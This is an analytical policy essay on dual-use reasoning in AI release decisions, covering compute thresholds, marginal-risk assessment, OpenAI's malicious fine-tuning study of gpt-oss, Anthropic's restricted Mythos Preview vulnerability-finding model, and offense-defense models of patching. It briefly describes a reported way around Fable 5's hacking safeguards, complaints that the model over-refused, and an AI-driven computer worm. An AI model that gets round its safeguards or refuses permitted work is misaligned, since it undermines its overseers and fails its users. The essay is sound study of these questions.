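Under the order's legal definition, a dual-use foundation model had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model that met these criteria still counted if its developer had added safeguards.

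Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it is trained, and in 2023 experts had not agreed on a test to use afterward. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical thresholds for reporting models, and it set temporary ones in the meantime. A company had to report a model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

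A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. It is large enough to meet the definition but uses only about a sixteenth of the computing that triggered a report.

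By the same rule, training the DNA model Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 20 times the biological threshold, though the order had been revoked by the time Evo 2 appeared. The developers' main precaution was to leave viruses that infect people out of the training data. This would have made almost no difference to the count, because a threshold of this kind depends on how much data a model learns from, not on what the data contain.

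Computing power is still a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, because a company knows in advance how much it will use and a general model has too many uses for officials to list. But it is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. European law still relies mainly on computing power, but the European Commission may also designate a model because of what it can do, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. This allows some of the judgment that the American thresholds left out.

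### Marginal risk, step by step

A model's ability to help with something dangerous doesn't settle whether to release it, since a search engine may help just as much. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds. The analyst names a specific threat, describes the risk and defenses that exist without the model, looks for evidence of added risk, and assesses how easily people could defend against it. The analyst should also state any assumptions. The paper applies this method to two cases, with roughly the following results.

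| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers automate the search for flaws | Abusers make images without consent |
| Existing risk | Automatic search tools are already common | Editing software and older fakes exist |
| Existing defenses | Programmers search for flaws and patch them | Websites remove images; some laws apply |
| Added risk | Low in 2024 | Considerable, since images become quick and cheap to make |
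| Ease of defending | Fairly easy, as defenders can use the same models | Hard |

The result of the comparison is the opposite of what many people would guess from the word "cyberattack". It also led Kapoor and colleagues to criticize the research of the time, most of which could not show how much risk open models added. For example, researchers might report that a chatbot gave out facts about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same facts were on the internet.

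The framework has two weaknesses. Each assessment covers only the models that exist at the time, but a developer can't withdraw open weights when the assessment changes. The existing risk also includes the risk from every model other developers have already released, so small increases can accumulate across companies, as they can across the stages of one release.

### The American decision to wait

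The 2023 order also required the Commerce Department to study open weights. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions or rule out future ones. It advised the government not to restrict open models for now, but to collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act on it.

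Supporters of open weights argue that outside researchers can examine a model's inner workings instead of just asking it questions. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sharing patient records, and small companies don't have to depend on a few large ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can modify these models for their own needs.

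Opponents of open release reply that users can also remove the safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can see suspicious requests, close accounts and correct mistakes, but can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machine. The main benefit and the main danger of open release both come from the freedom to modify the model, so no technical fix is likely to remove the danger completely and keep the benefit.

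Waiting for evidence was defensible in 2024, when open models added little to most threats. Waiting works less well if a new model is suddenly much more capable than the last one. By the time officials have evidence about that model, thousands of people may have copied it, and the government can restrict only later models.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tried to assess the risks of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, before publishing them in August 2025. The accompanying study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), examined how dangerous the larger model could become if a skilled team deliberately trained it for misuse in biology or hacking. A test of the model as released would have missed this danger, because users can modify open-weight models.

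OpenAI compared its misuse version with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The misuse version did worse than o3, which was itself below the "high" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy in both fields. In biology it may have been slightly ahead of the other open models, but on most tests at least one of them came close without special training. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release.

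The comparison with o3 roughly indicates absolute danger, provided that OpenAI set its risk threshold correctly. It doesn't measure marginal risk, because OpenAI could monitor people who used o3 but can't monitor people who download gpt-oss. The comparison with open models does measure marginal risk, but the result depends on what three other companies had already published, and any of them could later use gpt-oss as a baseline for its own release.

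Even so, the study gave OpenAI a much better basis for a decision than it had for GPT-2. The company named two threats, assumed a capable attacker and compared the result with what that attacker could already download. The study would have been more persuasive if OpenAI had said beforehand which findings would have stopped the release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The reassuring 2024 finding about software flaws held for about two years. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later broke HAWK, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

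Anthropic gave the model first to companies and nonprofits that look after widely used software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped to release models of this strength to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers.

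Early on, the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system. In FFmpeg, a program that plays video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automatic tools had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a computer. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

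Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in a May update that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview in one version of its Firefox browser and fixed them. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's best model. This comparison is the closest to a direct measurement of what the stronger model added, because the same organization examined much the same program. It is still approximate, since Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

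Free software maintained by volunteers did less well. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published the numbers at each stage.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked so far, nearly all by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and serious | 1,094 |
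| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The often-repeated figure of 6,202 is therefore the model's own estimate. If the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, about 3,900 are serious. The 530 reports include unchecked findings because some maintainers asked to see them immediately. Others asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to write patches.

Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had patches by late May, though Anthropic points out that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Patching was limited by a shortage of people with the time and authority to change the code, which access to the strongest model did not fix.

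### Who was left out

The first group consisted mostly of large technology companies. A good argument for starting with them is that one fix by Microsoft or Apple protects a huge number of customers who never use the model. But hospitals and water companies also run specialized equipment and software that those firms don't make.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented at first. The company also expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, compared with the roughly 200 that had access at the time.

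Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts dismissed such limited releases as marketing, though most agreed that the danger was real. The patched flaws are real whatever the motive. Safety and marketing motives are hard to separate, because a model too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and Anthropic planned to charge its partners once the free use ran out.

Other developers made similar choices. In April OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, and initially limited it to "qualified customers". It also restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. In the TIME article *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, Ostrovsky (2026) called these releases part of a "new and concerning trend." Ostrovsky also asks who should govern access, according to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

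Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, decided which hospitals and countries could examine their software with the best available tool. It had to decide quickly, and no public body was ready to do so. But a company has commercial reasons to favor its large customers, and an organization it turns down has nobody to appeal to. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to the work.

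University researchers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) described a self-spreading program that uses AI to plan its attacks. Before publishing, they consulted several university offices and notified parts of the Canadian government. They withheld the code and the details most useful to an attacker, but promised to publish their test environment.

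Guan's team and the university were still working out how vetted researchers could apply for the code when the preprint appeared. The biologists who tested DNA screening had settled such an arrangement before they published. Guan's team had a reasonable excuse for not waiting longer, since no single supplier could have fixed the problem in the meantime. But until researchers can apply, outside defenders have to work from an incomplete description.

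### When the government intervened

By June 2026 Anthropic was selling a model, Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards against its use for hacking. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

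The government did not explain its concern in its letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company argued that the marginal risk was small because the flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

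This is one side's account, and the company had a lot of money at stake. If it is accurate, attackers and defenders can type the same request, so a strict safeguard against hacking obstructs both, as limits on cryptography research do. Many users had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much.

A developer can decide how much access to give by judging the person instead of the request. In October Anthropic reorganized its access for security professionals into three tiers. They apply for the tier that suits their work, and the models then refuse fewer of their requests. Anthropic's most capable models, including a newer Mythos, were available in every tier. This system can reach more people than a list of invited companies did.

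### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. These classifiers are programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

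Some news reports conflated this pause with a second decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The pause on release applies to existing models and ends when the classifiers are good enough. In this respect it is better designed than the staged release of GPT-2, whose stages did not depend on fixing any problem. However, Anthropic alone decides when its classifiers are good enough, and it loses revenue until they are.

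In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) objects to developers using models that they withhold from the public. Amodei had proposed a law making laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel would also require the developer to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way, so that everyone can learn how it behaves.

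The proposal would stop laboratories from rapidly developing systems that nobody outside has seen. It would also pressure them to release a model like Mythos Preview before software makers had fixed the vulnerabilities it could find. Giving outside evaluators early access would provide some of the same scrutiny with less danger. Anthropic has begun to do this, with evaluators working inside the company.

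### How long a lead lasts

Withholding a model gives defenders a head start that lasts until attackers can get an equally good one. Attackers may use a rival's hosted model, steal a model, or download open weights. Open weights matter most because no company can refuse a request or close an account once attackers have them.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates of how long ago the best closed models had the scores that the best open models have now. On its general index, the group estimates that this gap has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap is longer in hacking and related skills. In October, GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level that closed models had reached in these skills six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in the summer that the gap in these skills was four to seven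 months, according to Semafor.

If the gap of four to seven months holds for Mythos Preview, defenders could expect a comparable open model between August and November 2026. Anthropic was more optimistic in June, when it estimated that other companies would need another six to twelve months to catch up. Happe and colleagues are less optimistic. They describe GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Mythos Preview, as comparably capable. If they are right, Mythos Preview's lead over hosted models lasted only weeks. None of these dates is firm, partly because an index score can hide large differences in particular skills.

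Even a four-month lead should usually be enough to patch a single flaw in well-maintained software and get the update installed. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, though that average presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, which would make the true figure longer. Users then have to install the update, which has for years taken weeks to months, according to Just Security. If patching took two weeks and installation took three months, only about two weeks of the lead would remain.

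Maintainers of open-source projects patched 75 serious flaws in roughly the first six weeks of Project Glasswing, or about 50 a month. At that pace, patching 3,900 would take six and a half years. To finish within six months, they would have to work 13 times as fast. The pace has probably risen since May, because many of the reports were still new then, but a thirteenfold increase from the same volunteers seems unlikely without much more money or help from AI in writing the patches.

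The gap also protects users only from flaws that are still secret, and repairs to open-source software are often public before users receive them. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Firefox's programmers had published but not yet shipped, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The head start on such a flaw ends the day its repair becomes public, however far ahead the best closed models are. Faster updates would protect users in this case, but restricting the model for longer would not.

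If closed models stay several months ahead, restricting access to them gives defenders a new head start with each generation, which they can use to check new programs before selling them. Restriction may also lengthen the gap, because developers of open models can train on the answers of hosted ones and get fewer answers when access is limited. But each generation finds flaws that the last one missed. If maintainers can't fix one batch before the next arrives, open models will be able to find a growing number of unrepaired flaws, many of which the maintainers will already have known about.

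## What makes dual-use reasoning informative: the cases compared

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in 2026, it had a particular danger in mind, and software makers could use the extra time to fix their programs. OpenAI had neither advantage when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. Weighing good uses against harmful ones was therefore much more helpful for the Mythos Preview decision, although both models had many uses.

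The earlier cases suggest the hypothesis that dual-use reasoning helps most when researchers have a specific item that few others have, can identify its harmful use, and can gain time for a protective step by restricting it. The table compares the cases on the relevant features. A case has several rows if people made different decisions about different items.

| Item | Specific or general? | Harmful use known in advance? | What else does an attacker need? | Who could find it alone? | Can researchers warn defenders first? | Does a fix exist? | Is release reversible? |
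|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers, 2012 | Specific: two altered strains | Yes: starting a pandemic | A laboratory and trained virologists | Other skilled flu laboratories | Not securely: no channel existed | No quick one: vaccines take too long | No: readers keep the methods |
| AI-designed poisons, 2022 | Specific: 40,000 molecules | Yes: poisoning people | A chemist able to make them | Experts with similar software | Yes, but few needed the list | Only checks by suppliers and laboratories | List never released |
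| Evo 2, 2025 | General: models DNA from all branches of life | Partly: designing human viruses | The missing virus data and a laboratory | Teams with the data and computers | No: the public can't prepare | Partial: leaving out data | No: people can copy the weights |
| DNA-screening gap, 2023–25 | Specific: one kind of software | Yes: ordering toxin genes | A design that works in reality | Capable protein designers | Yes: ten months in private | Yes: software patches | Paper no; access to the data can end |
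| Public-key papers, 1976–77 | General: protects any message | Disputed: officials feared losing intelligence | Programmers to build products | Two academics did, outside government | No agreement on who the defenders were | None needed by users: it was a protection | No: thousands of readers wanted copies |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974–90 | Specific: one way to attack ciphers | Yes: reading secret messages | Many messages of the attacker's choosing | Very few: academics took until 1988 | Yes: IBM protected DES first | Yes: better tables in the cipher | Secret until 1990 |
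| Encryption exports, 1992–2000 | General: protects any message | Disputed: it depended on whose messages | Nothing: products were ready to use | Many: 1,181 products worldwide by 1996 | No agreement on who the defenders were | None needed by users: it was a protection | No: copies spread abroad |
| HAWK attack, 2026 | Specific: one signature method | Yes: forging signatures | For real keys, more computing than exists | Specialists with a small hint | Yes: designers heard in June | Yes: choose another method | No: the code is public |
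| Lattice papers, 2026 | Specific: certain structured lattices | Yes: breaking newer encryption | An impossibly large quantum computer | Unknown: perhaps laboratories with similar models | Yes: two weeks of private review | Partly: few standard alternatives | No: the papers are public |
| Withheld encryption weaknesses, 2026 | Specific: flaws in certain methods | Yes: defeating encryption in use | Much computing power, reportedly | Two companies, perhaps others soon | Yes: governments, then a public warning | Yes: post-quantum standards | Methods never released |
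| GPT-2, 2019 | General: writes any kind of text | Partly: OpenAI missed the most disruptive use | For most people, a convenient tool | Many: two students copied it | No: every reader was a target | No: people can't drop their reading habits | No: the weights are public |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | General: many language tasks | Partly: OpenAI tested two threats | Skill to retrain it for misuse | Rivals had nearly equal models | Not for every possible misuse | Partial: users can remove safeguards | No: the weights are public |
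| Mythos Preview, 2026 | General, but one ability stood out | Yes: attacking software | Access to the model | Other developers, in weeks or months | Yes: about 200 organizations | Yes, but patching is slow | Partly: Anthropic can end access |

### Which features mattered

Reversibility can't explain why researchers published some results and withheld others, because almost nobody who publishes can take a result back. A developer can switch off a hosted model, but users keep whatever they have already learned from it. Irreversibility does make a mistake more serious.

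Having a harmful use that researchers can name and test also matters more than being specific, though specific items usually have one. In all seven rows about a specific item, somebody could name the harmful use in advance. In five of the six rows about something general, people could name only some of the harmful uses, or disagreed about what counted as harm. The exception is Mythos Preview, which can do thousands of things, but Anthropic could test one dangerous ability and identify people who needed protection from it.

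Researchers who know of a harmful use know what to estimate, but they can't decide whether to publish from that alone. Publishing the attack on HAWK exposed nobody, while the weaknesses withheld in December 2026 affected systems that people needed time to replace. The DNA-screening gap and the bird flu papers could both be misused in obvious ways, but only the screening gap could be repaired quickly.

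### Cases that break the pattern

HAWK does not fit the hypothesis. Other specialists could probably have found the attack, and secrecy would not have given anyone useful time, yet weighing its uses still clearly favored publishing. Whether others could find a result and whether secrecy would give anyone useful time therefore bear on the decision to restrict it, but researchers can reason well about a result even when neither favors secrecy.

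The list of AI-designed poisons is an exception to the pattern for a different reason. Withholding it gave no one time to make a repair, but was still right because hardly any defender needed the list. The same is true of centrifuge designs. A restriction needs to provide time for a repair only when it also hinders defenders.

Differential cryptanalysis nominally meets every condition. But IBM and the NSA did not warn the designers of other ciphers, so most of the people at risk didn't know they needed the protective step that the secrecy allowed time for.

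A better version of the hypothesis separates whether researchers can reason usefully about a result from whether they should restrict it. They can reason usefully if they can name a harmful use and estimate how much the result adds to it. They then have a good case for restricting the result if few attackers could get it another way, and if defenders will use the delay or lose little by waiting. The thirteen cases in the table can't prove this. People remember them because somebody thought they were dangerous, so the table leaves out the many results that researchers published without worrying about misuse.

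### Whom a restriction delays

Knowing who could get a result anyway, and not just how many people could, helps in judging how much time a restriction gains. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of an AI system using three groups: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and ordinary defenders. Under restriction, the sophisticated attackers and the defenders look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a rival's model, and each has a constant chance of finding one at any moment. If these attackers find substitutes faster, restriction gives them an advantage over the defenders.

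Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the released model, and defenders take 1.43. After one year, the chance of still lacking a substitute is 39 percent for an attacker and 50 percent for a defender, so if the model is equally useful to both, release benefits defenders more. However, opportunistic attackers may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, in which case release gives them nearly its full benefit. These rates are assumed, and under different assumptions any of the four release policies Commey compares can come out best.

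A developer can instead give chosen defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works only if they finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need 1/μ months on average, attackers need 1/λ months, and the public release comes after τ months. Under Commey's assumptions, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

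For example, if attackers need six months on average and the developer waits six months, defenders who need two months on average have a 74 percent chance of succeeding, while those who need a year have a 26 percent chance. Waiting forever would raise these figures only to 75 and 33 percent. Helping slow defenders work faster would therefore help more than a longer delay, which fits the experience of the volunteers who received Anthropic's flaw reports. The real probabilities would probably be lower, because the model leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders and repairs that don't work.

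### Why the reasoning says little about general methods

A label helps a reviewer only if it applies to some papers and not others. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 papers are dangerous to publish, and that reviewers call all 10 of them dual-use along with 950 of the rest. A paper with the label then has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the same as without it. Now suppose the reviewers instead ask whether a paper contains a working attack on something people rely on, and the answer is yes for 8 of the dangerous papers and 20 of the others. A paper for which the answer is yes then has a 29 percent chance of being dangerous.

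*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in research on the security of language software. Authors can use an existing checklist to check whether anyone could use their paper's products for military purposes or to oppress or manipulate people. Lent and colleagues point out that the answer in this field will typically be "yes". The checklist may remind authors to think about misuse, but it can't help them decide which papers need special care.

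Reviewers of a general training method also have nothing definite to weigh. Its harms and benefits both depend on what other people build with it, which data they use and whom they let use the product. In 1976 nobody could have drawn up a useful list of everything people would do with public-key cryptography. Reviewers who try to list a method's uses will find more of whichever kind, good or bad, they already expect from AI.

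It helps to judge narrower lines of research separately. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that an AI lie detector, a robot soldier and a program that poses as a person on a dating app may differ in how much publication helps attackers and defenders. Separate judgments work for applications, but a better training method could contribute to all three.

Authors don't always act to prevent a harmful use, even when it is obvious. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers about AI agents that break into computer systems. Of these, 57 percent acknowledged possible misuse, but only 15 percent reported a concrete measure against it. Half the papers released code or included prompts for attacks, while 7 percent said they withheld code or limited access to it for security reasons. By contrast, 91 percent described precautions that protected the experiment. Some authors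 may have done more than they reported, but many acknowledged dual use instead of planning for it.

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has a more useful rule. According to Happe and Cito, authors must list the measures they took or, if they took none, the risks that remain. The rule makes them consider who could act on the danger.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) makes a more specific argument. The paper measures how posts on public websites influence the sources that AI search engines cite, which could help people manipulate those engines. It argues for publication on the grounds that companies already sell such manipulation and defenders need the measurements to set priorities. It withholds the templates for generating posts, which would help an attacker most directly. The claim that the measurements help defenders more than attackers is a judgment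 rather than a finding, but readers can at least examine it.

### Reviewing research before the results exist

Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* that researchers should assess AI's dual-use risks early because AI is hard to govern. The article recommends checklists, registering research plans in advance, and ethics committees like those in medicine. Sharma and colleagues, who screened biology preprints, similarly propose a short self-assessment in grant applications for high-consequence research.

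The best evidence for acting early is that late review seems to change little. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 papers that reviewers at ICLR, a large AI conference, had flagged for ethical concerns. Each paper had been withdrawn or rejected, then published or posted in a new version. Of the new versions, 217 had no visible change in response to the concern, and 153 changed mainly the wording. Only 76, or 17 percent, changed the methods or procedures, such as who could use the data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

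The flags covered every kind of ethical concern, not only misuse, and the study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It still suggests that reviewers have little influence once the experiments are finished. Impact statements come equally late. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) suggests that they could help researchers notice problems sooner. But *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) found that some NeurIPS 2020 authors mentioned no negative consequences or denied that there were any.

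Stanford University tried reviewing projects before they began. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe a panel that AI researchers had to satisfy before a university funding program released their grants. Researchers raised dual use in 10 of 35 smaller proposals, and panelists raised it in 8. Panelists identified at least one new ethical issue in 26 of the 35. In a survey, 58 percent of the researchers who replied said the process had influenced their project's design.

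One team planned AI models that would interpret satellite images for environmental work. It warned that authoritarian governments could use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments could already collect the data they needed. The panelists replied that this argument assumed governments would find other datasets more attractive, and suggested studying how governments watched people in each region. Such a study is a sensible way to examine marginal risk, and the team could still act on the advice.

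But Bernstein and colleagues measured which risks people raised, not whether those predictions were correct. A medical researcher who went through the process said "the hard stuff is figuring out how important a particular ethical concern is." The panel had not helped much with that, and researchers need to judge how important a concern is before they can decide what to publish.

The historical cases offer mixed evidence about whether people can foresee misuse early. Evo 2's makers identified a danger before they trained the model. The officials who checked Fouchier's bird flu project missed a danger they could have foreseen, and the proposal that led to RSA was too general to reveal any. Early reviewers can probably foresee misuse when a proposal describes a particular result and somebody asks what a reader could do with it, but they will mostly be guessing when it describes a general method.

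Early review is more reliable for preparing than for predicting results. A panel doesn't need to know what the research will find to settle whom the researchers would warn, who would store sensitive data and which finding would make them stop. Guan and colleagues report that talking to officials before publication influenced how they contained their AI-driven computer worm and what they released.

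Reviewers should also look at a project again when its results arrive. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing a report on research ethics committees, says that these committees struggle with harms that arise during AI projects and recommends review in several stages. Committees will need help with this, since few of them could judge how soon a rival might find the same flaw. *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research* (2021) argues that they should not bear the responsibility alone.

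### Two hypothetical papers

A hypothetical paper describes a method that cuts the computing needed to train any language model by 30 percent. Its authors can't name a harmful use beyond making everything people already do with language models cheaper. An attacker would still need data, computers and skilled staff. Several laboratories would probably find something similar, since all of them want to save money. There is no particular group to warn and no flaw to repair, and the authors could not withdraw the method once others had learned it.

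The authors would learn almost nothing about whether to publish by listing the good and harmful uses of this method. They could still consider how it affects legal thresholds. A model that used to need 10^26 operations would now need 7 × 10^25, so it could fall below a threshold without being any less capable. Officials who rely on such thresholds should hear about the method early enough to adjust them. Whether the whole field should make AI development cheaper is also a serious question, but it concerns the pace of AI progress, and the authors can't settle it by listing this paper's uses. If tests showed that the method worked unusually well on virus data, the authors would have a particular danger to assess and should redo their analysis.

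Another hypothetical case is a tool that finds places where a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. The authors have run it on widely used software and found 300 flaws. The tool is specific, and its harmful use is obvious, because criminals can use such flaws to take over computers. They would still have to turn each flaw into a working attack, but AI has made that much easier. Many other people could find the same flaws with general AI models. The authors can warn the programs' maintainers before releasing the tool so that they can write patches, but nobody can recall the tool once it is public.

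Given these answers, the authors should report the flaws privately, let other maintainers apply to use the tool, and publish it on a fixed date. Keeping the list of flaws secret after that would achieve little, because anyone could run the tool on the same programs. If repairs take two months on average and attackers need six to find a substitute, then under Commey's assumptions any one repair has a 65 percent chance of being ready in time with a three-month wait. Doubling the wait raises this to 74 percent but also delays maintainers who haven't received access. If repairs take a year on average, the chance with a three-month wait is only 18 percent, and the authors would do more good by helping to write patches than by waiting longer.

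## Differences between attack and defense that the dual-use label hides

A tool that finds flaws in software and a design for a uranium centrifuge both have good and bad uses, but only the tool helps people defend against its bad uses, because maintainers can use it to repair their programs. A researcher who knows only that a result is dual-use can't tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it, which of them will gain first, or how much each will have to spend.

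The answers can also change after publication. Happe and colleagues mention cochise, a research prototype that uses a language model to break into computer networks. Its success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. Anyone with a copy could get this improvement by switching to a newer model, even if nobody published anything more about cochise.

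### What happens when both sides invest more

Whether a technology favors attack or defense can depend on how much both sides invest, though people often treat the advantage as fixed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study how the advantage changes when both sides increase investment by the same proportion. In their models of land invasions and of attacks on software, more investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

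The invasion model shows how equal increases in both sides' troops can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose an army could cross a border at any of 10 points, each with room for one unit of attackers, and every defender at a point cancels out two attackers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, and by Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula 0.8 units break through. If each side has three units, 1.2 break through. If each has five, nobody gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to cancel the one unit of attackers that fits there.

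Software flaws are like the crossing points, except that each side has to search for them. When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. But when both sides find nearly all of the flaws, the defender has repaired almost everything the attacker could use.

Missile defense is probably an exception. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. On average, about 9 percent of the missiles get through, or 0.9 out of 10 and 9 out of 100. More weapons on both sides therefore always help the attacker, unless the ship can fill the sky with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt.

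Defenders eventually benefit only if they can close nearly all the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and attacks with pathogens for later research, so their result only weakly supports publishing research on biology or machine-written propaganda. GPT-2's text exploited readers' trust in fluent writing, and nobody can list the gaps in that trust and close them one by one.

### A model with ten flaws

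The following version of the software model is only an illustration. A system has 10 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with chance x. The attacker needs one flaw that the defender missed. For each flaw the chance of this is x(1 − x), so the attacker succeeds with chance

1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10.

The model assumes that the two sides are equally skilled, that they search independently, and that nobody adds new flaws. Above all, it assumes that the defender patches every flaw instantly and that every user gets the patch immediately.

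To relax this last assumption, let f be the share of the defender's discoveries that users have patched before the attacker strikes. The chance for each flaw becomes x(1 − fx).

| Chance x of finding each flaw | Attacker succeeds if all patches arrive in time | If 90% arrive in time | If 50% arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 85% | 99.9% |
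| 0.99 | 9% | 68% | 99.9% |

If attackers and defenders each find a share x of the flaws, and defenders patch a share f of their finds in time, then search tools that improve equally for both sides help the attacker until x reaches 1/(2f) and help the defender after that. With instant patching (f = 1), the turning point comes when each side finds half the flaws. If only half the patches arrive in time, it comes only when each side finds every flaw, so better tools help the attacker all the way. Defenders who patch less than half of their finds in time therefore lose from any improvement that both sides share equally.

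The real figures for open-source software are well below one half. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by November 2 and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent. This share differs somewhat from f in the model because many reports were recent, Anthropic may not know about some patches, and attackers may not be looking for most of these flaws. By contrast, a single Firefox release fixed all 271 flaws that Mozilla announced in April. The same AI model, Mythos Preview, found flaws in both cases, but it probably improved security more for Firefox users than for users of a neglected library.

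The attacker's chance of success also depends on whether the two searches are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might find more of the same flaws than people do, which would favor defenders. Suppose x is 0.5 and, for each flaw, the attacker's search has an 80 percent chance of copying the defender's result and is independent otherwise. With instant patching, the attacker's chance of success falls from 94 to 40 percent. With half the patches late, it is still 96 percent, because the attacker can use flaws that the defender has found but not yet fixed.

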